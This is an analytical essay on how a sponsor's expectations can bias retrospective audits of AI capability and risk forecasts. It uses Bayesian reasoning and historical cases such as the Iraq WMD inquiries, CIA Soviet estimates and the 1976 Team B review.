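# Auditing past predictions about AI capability and risk when the sponsor expects a particular answer

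## What a retrospective audit measures and how a sponsor's belief can decide it

A retrospective audit of AI predictions compares what people predicted about artificial intelligence with what later happened. The sponsor orders the audit and usually pays for it, and the auditor carries it out. Older examples of similar work include government inquiries after intelligence failures and the reviews that central banks and budget offices do of their own economic forecasts. Sponsors of any such review often already suspect that the predictions were too alarming, or not alarming enough, and that suspicion can influence the result even if nobody falsifies anything.

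### What auditors examine

Forecasts of capability are the easiest predictions to audit. A forecaster predicts that an AI model will reach a certain score on a certain test, or do a certain job unaided, by a certain date, and the auditor checks whether it did. Forecasts of harm are harder to audit because the damage an AI system does depends not only on the model but also on who can get hold of it, how well the potential victims defend themselves and whether anyone heeded the forecast. A forecaster can therefore be right about capability and wrong about harm in a single sentence. Suppose someone wrote in 2024 that by 2026 an AI model would break into computer systems better than most professionals, and that a major bank would collapse as a result. If only the first half comes true, an auditor who grades the sentence as a whole records a failure, while one who grades each half separately records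 a success on capability and an error on harm.

Auditors also look back at dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Developers use the results to predict whether the model would be dangerous and to decide whether to release it. Auditors check that prediction for false alarms (dangers that were absent) and misses (dangers that were present but not found).

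Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make, through prompting, tools and further training, to get a model to show its full ability. A model that fails after an afternoon of prompting may pass after a month of work, so weak elicitation tends to produce misses. Testers also need to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with only their other resources. A model that recites a textbook perfectly gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook, so testers who measure only recitation will tend to raise false alarms.

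### Accuracy and direction of error

Overprediction means predicting more capability, speed or harm than occurred, and underprediction means predicting less. Both terms describe the direction of an error, while accuracy depends on its size, so the more accurate of two forecasters can also be the one who leans more in one direction. Suppose two forecasters each predict a model's scores on two tests, and the model scores 60 on both. The first predicted 40 and 80, missing by 20 points each time, but the two errors average to zero. The second predicted 65 for both tests, missing by only 5 points each time, but too high on both. If the sponsor asks only whether the forecasts ran too high on average, the auditor has to answer no for the first forecaster and yes for the second, even though the second was more accurate.

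Auditors often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of a disaster that never came scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, and a 30% forecast of a disaster that did come scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. The first forecast was above the outcome and the second was below it, so a ranking by Brier score doesn't show whether forecasters as a group were too alarming. A single outcome can't show this either, because an event with a true 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten.

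The word "alarming" is also ambiguous, because it covers capability, speed and harm. Forecasters could have expected too much harm and too little capability. A sponsor who believes the forecasts were too alarming can then cite the results on harm, while one who believes they weren't alarming enough can cite the results on capability.

### Sponsors who expect opposite answers

In August 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", "doomer" being a dismissive name for people who expect AI to bring catastrophe. His post, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), is a small audit that compares a forecast with what he observed. The forecast was that one leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Sacks observed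 instead that the leading models clustered around similar benchmark results, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were growing more specialised. He did not deny that AI was improving, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes his caveat that the situation could change.

The observations are fair evidence that what that one forecast predicted had not happened by August 2025. They are much weaker evidence about whether models would gain dangerous skills while several companies stayed level with each other, or whether AI would do harm in some way that doesn't require a runaway leader. The label "Doomer narratives" covers more than Sacks tested. He also gave no date for the forecast, so it is hard to tell whether it was wrong or just hasn't come true yet.

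Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. In 2015 a fairly small community argued that AI would improve quickly and might reshape society, and some who dismissed the idea at the time now concede that the community was right. A few think it was too cautious, because capabilities arrived sooner than its forecasts implied. The concession is mostly about capability, and some who make it still doubt that the community's work has reduced the danger.

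Sponsors with this second belief are easy to imagine. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the leaders of all the major AI companies calling in September 2026 for slower development and urgent federal legislation. It also cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". A finding of overprediction would be awkward for a company whose chief executive has just asked for a slowdown, or for a foundation that has spent years funding AI safety research.

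According to Fortune (2025), Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of billionaires from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with the dangers of AI. But if a funder's belief is a reason to look harder at research that finds AI dangerous, the same applies to research that finds AI harmless and was paid for by an AI investor.

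A sponsor's belief can also change within weeks, as the US administration's did in the spring of 2026. On 20 March it published a framework for legislation that would have left American AI companies largely free of regulation. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an extraordinary ability to find weaknesses in software. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* reports that the model rattled the administration. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called financial executives to an urgent meeting. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested a licensing scheme like the one for new medicines. By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was weighing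 a formal government role in vetting new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes a shift from sneering dismissal to something like mild panic, in a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

The new mood did not last. In June President Donald Trump watered down a plan for a 90-day review of new models. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and industry leaders had warned that three months was a very long time in this field and could let China catch up. Someone who thought Mythos dangerous could still object to the delay for that reason. The government's actions also remained mixed. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.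 In September Trump and Sacks spoke more plainly. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", and Sacks told an interviewer for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic".

So if this government had ordered an audit of the same forecasts in March, May or September, it would probably have expected to find them too alarming in March, possibly not alarming enough in May, and too alarming again in September. Some of that change was reasonable, because Mythos was new evidence about capability and officials who changed their minds on seeing it were right to do so.

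Trump has since commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to a White House statement in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Sacks co-chairs the council, and Basu lists the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among its members. A report on risks is not quite a retrospective audit, and the council may reach conclusions Trump does not expect. More commissions are coming. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that in December the chairs of Trump's AI task force and the leaders of AI companies set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors.

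### A prior and a predetermined finding

A sponsor can reasonably hold a view before an audit begins. Statisticians call this a prior, meaning what someone believes, and how strongly, before seeing the audit's evidence. It is often the reason the audit exists, since a government that didn't suspect its forecasts were wrong would spend the money on something else. The problem arises when the finding is predetermined, so that the auditor would write much the same report whatever the facts. Audits can be predetermined to different degrees, which can be quantified with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence.

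Take a sponsor who is 80% sure that a set of forecasts was too alarming. To keep things simple, the forecasts either were too alarming or were not, and the auditor reports one or the other. This auditor is a friendly one, who reports "too alarming" 95% of the time when it is true and 85% of the time when it is false. After such a report, the sponsor's belief should be

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.76 / 0.93 ≈ 82%.

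The sponsor has paid for an audit and moved two points. The contrary report would carry more weight, because this auditor so seldom writes one:

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.15) = 0.04 / 0.07 ≈ 57%.

A hypothetical discriminating auditor, unlike the friendly one, reports "too alarming" 80% of the time when the predictions were too alarming and 20% of the time when they were not.

| | Friendly auditor | Discriminating auditor |
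|---|---|---|
| Reports "too alarming" when true | 95% | 80% |
| Reports "too alarming" when false | 85% | 20% |
| Sponsor's belief after "too alarming" | 82% | 94% |
| Sponsor's belief after the contrary report | 57% | 50% |
| Chance of a contrary report, as the sponsor sees it | 7% | 32% |

If the forecasts really were too alarming, the discriminating auditor is more likely than the friendly one to get it wrong (20% against 5%). Its report is still much stronger evidence, because the strength of a finding depends on how many times more likely the auditor is to reach it when it is true than when it is false. That ratio is 95 to 85, or about 1.1, for the friendly auditor and 4 for the discriminating one. When the ratio is 1, the finding is fully predetermined and the sponsor's belief stays at 80%. A sponsor who wants good support for its view should therefore hire an auditor who might well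 contradict it, since only such an auditor can raise its belief to 94%. The same reasoning applies, with the labels swapped, to a sponsor who is 80% sure that the forecasts were not alarming enough.

These rates are invented, and most of the damage comes from the difficulty of knowing a real auditor's rates. When a friendly auditor concludes that predictions were "too alarming", an undecided reader's confidence in that conclusion should rise from 50% to only 53%. A reader who mistakes that auditor for the discriminating one moves to 80%. An auditor can also mislead in good faith, by sharing the sponsor's prior and letting it settle the doubtful cases. The conclusion then already includes the prior, so a sponsor who combines it with their own prior counts the same belief twice.

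### Where belief can enter

Few auditors set out to have rates of 95% and 85%. They get there through choices that are mostly defensible one at a time, at seven steps:

1. The question. The sponsor usually writes the terms of reference, the statement of what the audit must, may and may not examine. "Did one company run away with the technology?" and "Did anyone expect AI to get this good at hacking?" are both fair questions about the same years, and anyone who follows the field can guess the answers beforehand.
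2. The auditors. A sponsor can choose people whose opinions it already knows, a charge that critics still bring against Team B, the outside panel that reviewed American intelligence estimates of the Soviet Union in 1976.
3. Money and access. An auditor may hope for another contract. A company may decide which models and records the auditor gets to see.
4. Selection. Every audit has a sampling frame, the list or rule that fixes which predictions can enter, and so does every published scorecard of AI forecasts. A frame that takes in only the most widely shared warnings will probably catch extreme ones. A frame full of confident statements about what AI would never do will turn up underprediction.
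5. Grading. Resolution is the decision on what actually happened for a given prediction, and the rule for making it. If someone predicted that AI would "transform" programming by 2026, the auditor has to say what counts as transformed, and by then knows which answer would please.
6. Statistics. Ten forecasts that rest on one shared assumption can fail together. An auditor who treats them as ten separate failures will find a strong lean where there may have been a single mistake.
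7. Reporting. Suppose a sponsor orders three independent audits, all from discriminating auditors, and publishes one that agrees with it if there is one. The public then reads "too alarming" 99% of the time when it is true and 49% when it is false, though every auditor did honest work. Silence is possible too. The small US government centre that tests new AI models has stopped publishing its results, and former officials told the Associated Press, in the article that ABC News carried, of a recent request that its staff report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that someone could alter or mute its findings, while others expect the closer tie to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

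## Setting the question: what inquiries into intelligence failures were allowed to ask

Sponsors can first influence an audit when they write its terms of reference. Intelligence failures are useful cases for studying this influence because governments have sometimes ordered several inquiries into the same mistake under different terms, so readers can compare what each inquiry could ask with what it found.

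The most studied recent case is Iraq. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had mobile factories for biological weapons and had stockpiled between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The British government had published a dossier with similar claims a month earlier. The two countries invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched for the weapons and found that the estimate was almost completely wrong.

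An inquiry into an intelligence failure might ask whether the agencies reasoned badly, whether politicians pressed them for a particular answer, and whether politicians exaggerated what the agencies told them. A government under criticism would find the first question the most comfortable and the third the least.

### Three inquiries into Iraq's weapons

| Inquiry | Who set its terms | What it left out | What it concluded about pressure on analysts |
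|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate intelligence committee (2004) | The committee, under a Republican chairman | The administration's use of the intelligence, put off until later | No evidence that pressure changed their judgments |
| Butler Review (2004) | Prime Minister Tony Blair | Whether Britain should have gone to war | No evidence that officials' policy concerns pulled assessments in any direction |
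| Robb-Silberman Commission (2005) | President George W. Bush | Policymakers' use of the intelligence | Analysts agreed that pressure had not changed their judgments, but their environment discouraged scepticism |

All three inquiries cleared politicians of distorting the analysts' judgments. Only the British one reported at the time on whether politicians had exaggerated the intelligence, because the Senate committee postponed that part of its work and the American commission had no authority to do it. Blair had asked a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, to look for discrepancies between the intelligence "gathered, evaluated and used by the Government". The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) therefore compared the public dossier with the secret assessments behind it. In a statement reproduced in the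 Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004), Butler said that the dossier left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was, and that its language, and Blair's, might have made the evidence look fuller and firmer than it was, but he found no deliberate distortion.

Butler's terms had gaps too. The Liberal Democrats refused to take part because they thought them too narrow, and other critics complained that the terms left out the reasons for going to war. Butler replied that the Franks inquiry into the Falklands war, the model for his own, had not been asked whether Britain was right to retake the islands. That is a fair point about precedent, but it doesn't answer the complaint. An earlier British inquiry was narrower still. Lord Hutton, a judge, was asked to investigate the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert involved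 in a dispute over the dossier, and he decided that the strength of the intelligence was outside his terms.

In the American WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the members wrote that they "were not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments". They interviewed policymakers only to learn how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments. The Senate committee, which could set its own terms, added officials' public statements to its inquiry in February 2004 but then postponed the subject. According to The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*, the committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, had promised to return to it. The committee did so in June 2008, by then under a Democratic chairman. It found that officials' statements about Iraq's weapons mostly matched the intelligence, though they left out disagreements among the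 agencies, and that suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda went beyond the intelligence. Taking up the postponed question produced a new finding, but because control of the committee had also changed, the finding can't be attributed to the question alone.

Some people treated the commission's narrow finding as a broad one. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, showed in *Wash. Times falsely claimed new intel report found that Bush adminstration* (2005) that a reporter had told readers the commission cleared the Bush administration of distorting the evidence. The commission had cleared the intelligence agencies of that and had not examined the administration. Roberts, quoted by The Washington Times (2005), was pleased with the report and thought it should end all inquiries into the intelligence used to make the case for war. Probably the greatest danger of narrow terms of reference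 is that a sponsor can use an audit to dismiss a question the auditor never examined, even when every sentence in the audit is true.

Auditors sometimes report findings on questions they did not specifically investigate. Butler's committee acknowledged that Britain's interest in Iraqi oil was outside its terms of reference and that it had taken no evidence specifically on the subject, but it still reported that it "saw no evidence" of oil as a motive for war. The members had some grounds for this, since they had read many policy papers and thought such a motive would have shown up in them. But their statement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had been looking for that motive.

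One simple remedy is to state what an inquiry did not examine alongside its findings. In 1979 a senior CIA official, Bruce Clarke, circulated a study of why the agency had been slow to see that the Shah of Iran might fall. In his covering note, he listed what the study was not, including "an inquiry into the impact of policy on intelligence", and told colleagues to read it with those limits in mind.

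### Reasoning back from a known failure

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, co-wrote that Iranian study and later examined the Iraq inquiries. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he says that he first suspected political pressure but came to think the official inquiries were largely right about it. His conclusion counts against the assumption that narrow terms of reference produce false findings.

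He reached that conclusion by making comparisons that the inquiries had neglected. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, so analysts didn't need pressure from Bush or Blair to believe it. American analysts also resisted pressure from the administration to find a working relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and kept reporting that there was no credible evidence of one. If pressure had been enough to decide their views on weapons, it should have changed their reports on al-Qaeda too.

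The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), a set of excerpts from an outside study, cites the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate as a sign, though not proof, of undue influence. Jervis concedes that subtle pressure is hard to rule out. He repeats an exchange in which Richard Kerr, who led one of the CIA's internal reviews, told the Senate committee's staff that some people always feel pushed. When the interviewer replied that the committee couldn't find any of them, Kerr suggested that they might be too wise to come and talk to it. Jervis had worked as a consultant to the CIA, so a sceptical reader may want to discount his interviews with its staff, but the comparison with foreign services doesn't depend on them.

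Jervis's main criticism is that investigators knew the estimates were wrong and inferred that the procedures behind them must have been bad. He finds it implausible that they would have written the same reports if soldiers had found the weapons. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, spent several days questioning intelligence officials before he presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003. Jervis is sure that if Powell had not done this, critics would have said that such diligence would have caught many of the mistakes. He thinks the analysts did make errors they could have corrected, but that better work would have made them less certain rather than led them to the opposite conclusion.

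Inquiries also tend to study only failures. Suppose an auditor finds that analysts agreed with one another too readily in nine of ten bad estimates. If they also did so in nine of ten good estimates, the habit doesn't help explain why the bad ones went wrong. If they did so in only three of ten good ones, the habit is three times as common among the failures and worth taking seriously. Jervis suspects that successes may show as much agreement as failures do. His own book covers two failures and no successes, a weakness he admits, though he also makes comparisons within each case.

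To their credit, the Iraq inquiries looked beyond Iraq. Butler's terms of reference covered other "countries of concern", and the commission studied several targets so that it would not judge the agencies by Iraq alone. It called Libya "fundamentally a success story" because the agencies had correctly assessed the country's nuclear and chemical programmes, and it credited new ways of collecting information. But testing its explanation of the Iraq failure would also require knowing whether the analysts who were right about Libya had relied just as heavily on old assumptions.

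An audit of AI forecasts can easily have the same gap. If the auditor studies only failed forecasts and finds that the forecasters extrapolated from past trends, the sponsor may conclude that extrapolation is a bad method, even though forecasters who were right may have done the same.

### How knowing the outcome changes the judgment

One cause of this backward reasoning is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975. In one, participants read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read the account without an ending, while four other groups each read that a different one of these endings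 had really happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been.

People who read an account of the war without an ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who also read that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21% without an ending and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas won. The account was otherwise the same, so the ending accounted for the extra 23 and 17 points. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated its likelihood.

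An auditor can't remove the bias that comes from knowing the result just by promising to ignore that result. A later British inquiry into the Iraq war, under Sir John Chilcot, noted at several points that its criticisms did not rely on hindsight. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, replied that the whole enterprise depended on hindsight, because successes rarely prompt an inquiry. Azamfirei (2026), in *Decisions, outcomes, and learning from what didn’t go wrong*, similarly warns intensive-care staff against judging a decision by whether the patient survived, since chance and a colleague's timely help also affect survival.

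Hindsight can favour sponsors who expect past predictions to look too alarmist as well as those who expect them to look too dismissive. It makes people seem hysterical for predicting an AI disaster that has not happened, and experts seem blind for dismissing something a model later did. Terms of reference can reduce this bias by requiring separate assessments of how accurate a prediction was and whether it was reasonable given what its author could have known.

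### Overcorrection after an earlier mistake

Butler's committee read British assessments of Iraq going back to 1990 and found an "over-reaction to previous errors" that a study of 2002 alone would probably have missed. Intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq before the Gulf War of 1991. The committee found that past underestimates affected later assessments for longer than past overestimates did, although both deserved the same attention. In the United States, the WMD Commission found that analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the war and missed some of its chemical weapons stores. Shaken by this, they were determined not to make the same mistake again.

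An analyst sometimes has good reason to give a worst-case figure. Butler's committee thought it would have been highly irresponsible to send soldiers into battle on the assumption that Iraq had no chemical weapons. But the committee describes how later assessments repeated such figures without saying that they were worst cases, and how officials then used them to check whether Iraq was telling the truth. If the worst case was 500 tons of some chemical and Iraq truthfully declared 100, the declaration would seem to be 400 tons short, and the shortfall would look like fresh evidence of concealment. This inference was more tempting because Iraq had concealed weapons programmes earlier in the 1990s.

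Butler's committee also thought the lesson of 1991 had been so one-sided because people highlight underestimates and forget overestimates, believing that overestimates do less harm. It advised that "attention needs to be paid to misjudgements in both directions".

This advice applies to AI. If a sponsor asks only why testers missed a dangerous capability, the testers will learn to raise more alarms, and a few years later another sponsor will have good reason to ask why so many were false. A sponsor who asks only about false alarms will teach testers to hold back warnings. Each audit could be accurate about the errors it covered and still make the next set of predictions worse.

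### The Soviet collapse and a question with its answer built in

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, many people asked why the CIA had failed to foresee it, assuming that it had failed. Stansfield Turner, who had run the agency from 1977 to 1981, gave the charge authority when he wrote that year of the "enormity of this failure". Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, notes that Turner was describing what he had heard while in office, and that much of the written record was still secret when he wrote. MacEachin, in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, quotes from the part that was never secret, including Turner's own annual testimony to Congress from 1977 to 1980, in which he called the Soviet economy "bleak" and its continued decline through most of the 1980s "inevitable".

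Berkowitz makes the question answerable by asking what the agencies said at different times before the Soviet collapse. Five to ten years ahead, they needed to notice the economic decline, and the CIA was reporting "serious strains" by July 1977. One to five years ahead, they needed to see how decline might turn into a political crisis, and their record on this is mixed. In 1985 the agencies jointly estimated that the country's troubles would not threaten Kremlin rule over the next five years "and for the foreseeable future". Berkowitz and Richelson, in *The CIA Vindicated*, note that the five years ran out just before the collapse. That reading is generous, because "the foreseeable future" has no end date. In 1989 the agencies jointly expected the regime to survive the next two years, but the CIA dissented. By November 1990 they agreed that "the Soviet Union as we have known it is finished".

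In the Soviet Union's last months the warnings became specific. A CIA memo of April 1991 described a possible coup by reactionary leaders. On 17 August the president's daily briefing said that hardliners might soon act, and they did so the next day. Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, discussed the briefing with President George H. W. Bush and recalled it as a serious warning, but Bush recalled that they had "no specific information on what might happen or when".

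The CIA's defenders have interests of their own. MacEachin ran the agency's Soviet analysis office from 1984 to 1989, and the CIA published his study. Berkowitz began his career at the agency. But outside economists who reviewed the CIA's work for a congressional committee in 1991 also found it hard to believe that anyone could read its annual public reports as describing a booming Soviet economy, though they criticised its measurements, especially its comparison of the Soviet and American economies. Berkowitz and Richelson concede that the agency sought false precision in trying to determine whether growth was 2.0% or 2.5%.

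The CIA saw the Soviet decline early, but the agencies expected the system to last longer than it did. The final warnings were good but gave no date for the coup. On this record, the CIA neither failed nor was quite vindicated. An inquiry that began by asking why the CIA failed would have found only that the agencies misjudged how long the system would last.

### A question that either answer could satisfy

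A sponsor who thinks that people cried wolf about AI might ask an auditor, "Why were the warnings exaggerated?" One with the opposite belief might ask, "Why did the warnings understate the danger?" Both state the direction of the error before anyone has measured it, as Team B's mandate did when it asked for the case that the Soviet threat was greater than official estimates held. Both cover only warnings, so a confident claim that AI would never manage some task can't count as a mistake. A neutral version would be:

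> Which of the predictions about AI capability, speed and harm that these people and organisations published between these dates were too high, too low or about right, and by how much? Which ones can't be judged yet?

The sponsor has to fill in the names and dates, and the rule for choosing them needs as much care as the wording. Judging capability, speed and harm separately lets the auditor report that forecasters underestimated one and overestimated another. The last clause matters because an auditor who must choose between "too high" and "too low" will be tempted to count a disaster predicted for 2030 as a false alarm in 2026.

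The auditor can ask why predictions failed after establishing whether any did. This analysis should include the predictions that came true, to see whether the forecasters who were wrong reasoned differently from those who were right, given what both could have known. The terms of reference should also cover whether people who relied on the predictions, including the sponsor, described them accurately. The Iraq inquiries suggest that a sponsor is most likely to leave out or postpone this last question.

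Before any work begins, the sponsor can check the audit's terms by writing the opening sentence of the published summary for each possible result: the predictions were too high, they were too low, they were about right, they erred in different directions on capability and harm, or it is too early to say. If the terms would stop an auditor from reaching or publishing any of these results, the sponsor should rewrite the terms.

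## Choosing the auditors: the Team B review of Soviet estimates in 1976

A sponsor can ask a fair question and still choose auditors whose answer it already knows. The standard example is the Team B review of 1976, in which outside experts re-examined what American intelligence agencies had been telling the president about Soviet nuclear weapons. The sponsor believed that the agencies had underestimated those weapons, and for much of the 1960s they had. By the time the review began, though, the agencies had started to overestimate them, which nobody could yet see.

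### A belief with evidence behind it

The sponsor was the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, scientists, retired officers and public figures who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work for the president. The review covered the yearly National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet strategic forces, meaning long-range nuclear weapons and the defences against them. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), it came about because the board thought these estimates understated Soviet progress.

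The opinion had grounds, since the Soviet Union built far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the late 1960s than the agencies had forecast. Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian who chaired the panel, gives two more recent reasons in his defence of it, *Team B* (1986). The analyst Albert Wohlstetter published evidence in 1974 that the agencies had persistently underestimated the threat, and at about the same time the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%.

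In August 1975 the board's chairman, George Anderson, proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Gerald Ford. Outside experts would work from the same data as the agencies' analysts and see whether they reached the same conclusions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted and won a delay. The board asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

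In *Breaking the ONE*, an archival history of the estimates, Pulcini thinks that electoral politics helped bring about the review. Ford was competing with Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Reagan was accusing the administration of letting the country fall behind. Pipes instead credits an internal CIA study of old estimates. He quotes the board's executive secretary, Lionel Olmer, who remembered the study as "so condemnatory" that Bush had no choice.

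Olmer seems to be describing a paper of 6 February 1976 on the estimates of the previous ten years, whose conclusions appear in Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Those conclusions are much more mixed than the indictment that Olmer, the sponsor's secretary, remembered. The paper credited the agencies with a good record of detecting new weapons early and tracking their deployment. It found that analysts had underrated the pressures in Moscow to keep building missiles, but also that they had expected missile defences to spread beyond Moscow, which did not happen, and had probably expected Soviet missiles to become highly accurate too soon. Pipes says that Colby picked serving and recently retired CIA staff for the study, so its mild tone may owe something to loyalty, although it did record errors in both directions.

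### Three panels and one confrontation

Bush and the board agreed on three panels, one on Soviet air defences, one on the accuracy of Soviet missiles and one on Soviet strategic objectives. The name "Team B" usually refers only to the panel on strategic objectives.

Team B's mandate favored one conclusion. In the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), the members describe their task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimates held. When Pipes asked CIA officials whether his team should judge between competing views or argue for a different one, they told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate. The members also assured readers that they had made "every endeavor to look objectively at the available evidence", but an advocate's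 case, even an honest one, is not an impartial judgment.

Accounts differ on who chose the members. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that people from the board "took an active role" in the selection for all three panels, and Pulcini writes that Bush asked the board to appoint the experts. Pipes insists that the CIA did the searching. By his account, he had never met a member of the board when Bush picked him, after two other candidates for the chair had fallen through. The CIA then gave him a list of mostly military officers and defence scientists. He took two names from it and added seven of his own.

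One of the seven was Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence who helped found a group that campaigned for higher military spending. Another was Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Pipes said the agency had always taken a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA. While running it, Graham had formally asked the administration to deal with the shortcomings of the estimates. Pipes was a known critic of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow.

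If Pipes is right about the procedure, the board did not have to pick anyone to get a team of critics, because the chairman was a critic and could recommend most of his colleagues. A sponsor worried about its own influence should therefore examine both its own nominations and the person who makes the rest.

Team B first met on 25 August 1976 and had to deliver its report by early November. CIA staff gave it the data that the agencies' analysts, now called Team A, were using for that year's estimate, and supplied more on request. Members had to read the most sensitive papers at CIA headquarters. The team had good access to the data but little time to study it. Pulcini reports that people in the agencies complained that a single look at raw data had not given the outsiders a long-term view of Soviet forces.

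Pipes recalls heated arguments among the members, and for a while it looked as though the last part of the report would need separate majority and minority statements. The team eventually negotiated a common text, which must have made the report more forceful but also hid from readers how far the members had disagreed.

Team B also decided to examine why earlier estimates had gone wrong, although the CIA had asked it to avoid "recriminations". Pipes compares this with the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which examined management as well as the faulty booster. He argues that a better estimate for one year would have been of little use if the agencies had then gone back to their old methods. The Senate committee criticized the decision to review past estimates, because Bush and the board had agreed that the panels would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.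 Pipes's argument for examining methods is reasonable, but it meant that people recruited to argue a case were also auditing past estimates.

On 5 November the two sides met at CIA headquarters. Howard Stoertz, who led Team A, let his junior staff open the argument, though some were barely out of graduate school. They faced generals, senior officials and professors from Team B. Pipes recalls that one question from his side left the first speaker open-mouthed until Stoertz stepped in. That silence reveals very little about Soviet missiles, since the speaker was a young analyst facing far more senior people. The Senate committee blamed the agencies for this mismatch.

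Accounts differ on what the meeting changed. Pipes says that when Team A presented its estimate to the board on 2 December, it agreed with his team on every essential point. In a letter to the magazine that published Pipes's article, Stoertz replied that official concern had been growing for several years as Soviet weapons programmes continued. He accepted that the three panels had made some valid points but denied that the agencies had simply adopted their views. The Senate committee also rejected a press report that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees".

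### Two kinds of panel under one sponsor

The Senate committee published its findings in February 1978. It considered outside review of the estimates legitimate and wanted more of it, but objected that the membership of the panel on objectives was "so structured that the outcome of the exercise was predetermined", because the members represented only one segment of opinion. The two technical panels, by contrast, had a real exchange with the agencies' analysts and "clearly made a constructive contribution".

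This contrast is the most useful evidence in the case, because the same board, with the same belief, obtained all three panels in the same year and helped to form each of them. The panels also examined the work of the same agencies under the same ground rules. A useful review was therefore possible even though the sponsor had a strong prior.

The reason for the difference is harder to establish. The committee blamed the panel's membership, but the panels also had different questions to answer. Missile accuracy is a narrow question, and people who disagree about it can examine the same test data together. Almost any evidence about what Soviet leaders hoped to achieve with their missiles can be read in two ways. Pipes says this is why the CIA had little trouble staffing the technical panels, while his own task required political judgment as well as technical expertise. The committee also did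 not compare the technical experts' opinions with those of Team B. Because there were only three panels and they differed in at least these two ways, nobody can separate the effect of the people from the effect of the question.

The committee praised the exchange of views as constructive, which doesn't mean that the agencies' later estimates were correct. From 1977 to 1980 the agencies overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, though Garthoff attributes this to surprisingly good results in Soviet missile tests rather than to the review.

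### Whether critics make good auditors

Three members of the subcommittee added separate views. Gary Hart, a Democrat, criticized the exercise more harshly than the committee had, calling it "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates more pessimistic. The other two defended Team B, and their arguments deserve more attention than they usually get.

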